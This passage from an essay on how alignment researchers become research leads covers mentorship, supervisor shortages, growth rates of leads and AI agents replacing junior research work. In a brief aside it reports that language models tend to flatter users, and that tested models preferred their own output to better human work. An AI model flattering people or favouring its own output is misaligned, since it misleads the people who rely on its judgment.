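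Nanda tells newcomers not to worry about research taste at first. He thinks they should start with skills that are quick to learn, which make taste easier to acquire later, and ideally rely on a mentor's judgment in the meantime. Those without a mentor can do small, unambitious projects that they are willing to abandon. Someone who finishes a project every three months chooses 16 projects in four years, while someone who takes six months chooses eight. Short projects teach less about ambitious problems, though, because a project that can succeed in three months usually extends something that already works.

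The quicker remedy is to ask someone who already has good judgment, which is the basis of Gleave's case for a doctorate. Olah suggests listing ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. He thinks exercises like this give less reliable feedback than trying the ideas, but can give orders of magnitude more of it.

A simple calculation shows why that can be a good trade. Suppose half of all ideas are good, a finished project always reveals whether its idea was good, and a mentor guesses correctly 70% of the time. Each guess then gives about 0.12 bits of information and each finished project gives one bit, so eight or nine guesses equal one project. A student who brings the mentor one idea a week gets about 200 guesses in four years. Together these give as much information as about 24 projects, three times as many as the student could finish in that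 time.

The calculation assumes that the mentor's mistakes are random, but real mentors have consistent blind spots. After 200 verdicts from a mentor who undervalues a type of research, a student may just learn to undervalue it too. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, raised a similar objection in response to Olah's exercises. He said most of his mistakes had come from listening to mentors he respected, and people had initially called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, and suspected that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start.

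A second mentor with different blind spots helps with this (Perez had two supervisors), and so does seeing ideas tested. Olah also recommends that researchers watch what happens when other people try an idea they have had themselves. He estimates that a researcher who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, so other people's results can give them feedback on many ideas they haven't tried. This feedback has grown with the field. When perhaps 50 people were doing alignment research, nobody would have tested most of a newcomer's ideas, but a newcomer today can expect to see some of them published within months.

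Wentworth lacked most of this. He still became independent faster than almost anyone else in the table, because he only needed a funder's confidence to do so. He has had much less chance than the others to find out whether it was justified.

### Too few supervisors

A mentor's judgment can substitute for years of experience only if there are enough mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people that money alone doesn't fix, because each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality suffers. MATS's account summarises impressions and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. Some large organisations, though, had room to train more people but couldn't get approval for the posts.

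Organisations with too few supervisors hire very selectively. They look for people who can set an agenda and work with little supervision from the start, and who are therefore already most of the way to being leads. They also rely more on references from researchers they know and trust than on credentials, interviews or even publications. This favours people who have already worked closely with a well-known researcher, as Hobbhahn had with Hubinger, over equally good people who worked alone.

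Fellowships are supposed to test whether a researcher can work independently, but several organisations told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent fellow from one who does well under close supervision. In three months, a mentor can see dozens of experiments but only one choice of project, which the mentor often made. Some organisations wanted longer trials for this reason. Others wanted trials of only four weeks so they could see four or five times as many candidates, though these would presumably reveal even less about independence.

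An organisation that hires only people who need little supervision leaves their training to others. This can be sensible for each organisation, because the people it trains may leave. The first employers of Olah, Nanda and Ziegler paid for part of their training, and all three became research leads elsewhere. But if every organisation waits for others to train people, the shortage continues. This is a fairly good argument for using philanthropic money to train people, as MATS does.

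If each lead trains four people over four years and one of them becomes a lead, the number of leads would double in four years, growing about 19% a year. This rate changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| People each lead trains in four years | Share who become leads | Leads after four years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 1.5 times as many | 11% |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 times as many | 19% |
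| 4 | 1 in 2 | 3 times as many | 32% |
| 8 | 1 in 4 | 3 times as many | 32% |

If the number of leads doubles over four years of training, it grows 19% a year. If training took six years, growth would be 12% a year, and if it took two, 41%. Some leads also stop leading or, like Hobbhahn and Shah, take on other work. If one lead in four stopped during the four years, growth would fall from 19% to 15%.

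With the field growing by 25% a year, 19% annual growth in the number of leads isn't enough. Each lead would have 22% more people to supervise after four years and nearly 50% more after eight. To keep up, about 1.4 of each lead's four trainees, or more than a third, would have to become leads every four years.

It might be easier to train more people than to raise the share who succeed. At the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda had 16 fellows, twice his usual number, because he finds it hard to get them to move on. Meeting them all in pairs would take 12 hours a week. He can manage this because he chooses people who already work well on their own, and he often doesn't read their code. He mainly gives them judgment they can't quickly get another way. If about 6% of the roughly 50 people he has mentored became leads, the minimum estimated for early MATS alumni, he would have trained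 three, compared with one for the lead who trains four people closely. Other teachers would also have contributed to their training, so he would deserve only part of the credit.

Leads could also hand over some of the supervision, such as weekly meetings and performance reviews, though they still have to say which ideas are bad. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that research managers are hard to find and needn't be great researchers, so experienced project managers or executive coaches can do the job well. After an earlier round of 31 interviews in 2024, MATS estimated that one manager made room for five to ten more researchers. The recent evidence comes largely through Kidd and MATS, which employs research managers itself. But Anthropic's interpretability team also wrote in 2024 that managers were its most important hire, because a lack of management was likely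 to limit its growth.

The shortage of supervisors slows juniors' learning because they get less of a mentor's time, but it also leads employers to promote people sooner because they need leads. The time from entry to leading can therefore fall even while training gets worse. A shorter average would be good news only if the new leads were as capable as the old ones, and promotion dates don't measure capability.

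Competition for places also moves some of the waiting to before entry, so a count that starts at entry misses it. Kidd reports that applications for MATS fellowships were rising by 80% a year. If that continued for four years while places grew by 25% a year, there would be about ten times as many applicants for two and a half times as many places, and an applicant's chance of getting in would fall to less than a quarter of its starting level. Hubinger and Nanda didn't face competition like that. A newcomer now might spend two years on applications and unpaid projects, then become a lead three years after their first funded work, and the records would show only the three years.

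### AI tools and the loss of junior work

MATS's categories of researcher include "Connectors", who create new research agendas, and "Iterators", who run experiments quickly within existing ones. In 2024 most organisations wanted Iterators. Small ones had little use for a second Connector because the founder was usually one already. At the end of 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd, describe the same shift.

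AI has since taken over a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

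Checking on training runs is typical work for a junior researcher. So is prototyping other people's ideas, which was much of Ziegler's work at OpenAI. Someone who prepared for six weeks today, as he did, would compete with AI agents for some of these tasks.

Agents do less well at the work that distinguishes leads. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's tasks, including planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models Hong tested fully met the standard on any task. On the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied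 on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings, which are mostly failures of research taste.

For a newcomer, the obvious benefit of an AI assistant is speed. Suppose a project takes six months, half of it spent on code and experiments. An assistant that doubles the speed of that half cuts the project to four and a half months, so the researcher can finish nearly 11 projects in four years instead of eight. Even if the code and experiments took no time, the number would only double to 16, because the researcher would still spend three months per project deciding what to ask, interpreting the results and explaining them. Nanda says that in interpretability, working out the right questions is often more than half of a project. Some of that work consists of quick experiments, which AI can speed up too, but a researcher still has to think about what they show.

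AI can also help people learn. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He finds people use them too passively, for example by asking for a summary of a paper. He would rather summarise the paper himself and ask the model what he got wrong, or have it set exercises. Because models tend to flatter the user, he pretends the work is someone else's and asks for harsh criticism. He advises people learning to code to write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand it.

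That last piece of advice matters because employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones do. Seniors notice when generated code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. The seniors presumably learned to notice by writing and debugging a lot of code by hand. A junior who never does this may produce just as much at first, but has less chance of learning to tell good work from bad. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it in alignment research, and it reflects well on the people reporting it.

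Handing routine coding to agents may matter less for future leads than for future engineers. Nothing in the seven careers suggests that years of routine coding teach someone to choose good problems, and agents could let newcomers practise choosing earlier. In 2021 Perez needed a grant to hire engineers for his projects. A newcomer with a few good agents can now decide what to try, hand over the experiments, look at the results and decide what to do next, which is a small version of what a lead does. They won't learn to supervise people this way, and unless they check the results properly, they are only practising giving instructions.

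Agents cost money, however, and company researchers have far more to spend. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. At the median rate, Wentworth's 2021 grant of $35,000 would last about two weeks. List prices overstate what OpenAI itself pays, and a careful independent researcher could get by on much less, particularly for theoretical work. But for experimental work, the independent route has probably become weaker relative to a company job.

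The loss of junior jobs may be more serious. These jobs paid a salary and also let newcomers work alongside people with better judgment, as Nanda did with Olah. If a small team like theirs now uses agents for the extra work, the experiments still get done, but no newcomer learns by working with the team. Fellowships replace some of this contact, usually for a few months instead of a few years.

A model that replaced the mentor would be available all day and could rate hundreds of ideas a week, but the models that Hong tested preferred their own output to better human work. A newcomer who relied on a mentor like that would pick up a consistent bias, and asking more often wouldn't remove it. For now, AI tools probably shorten the path most for people who already have a good mentor, since these people can use the tools to test more of the ideas that the mentor thinks are promising. For people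 without one, the loss of junior jobs could easily outweigh the benefit of faster experiments.

This could change before today's newcomers finish training. Fable's score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points between two versions whose results came out about three weeks apart. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and someone who enters alignment now and takes three years to become a lead will become one at the end of 2029. If OpenAI succeeds, that person will spend the second half of their training alongside systems that can do much of a contributor's job and possibly some of a lead's. The interviews are little help in predicting what employers will want by then. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well that year's findings held up.
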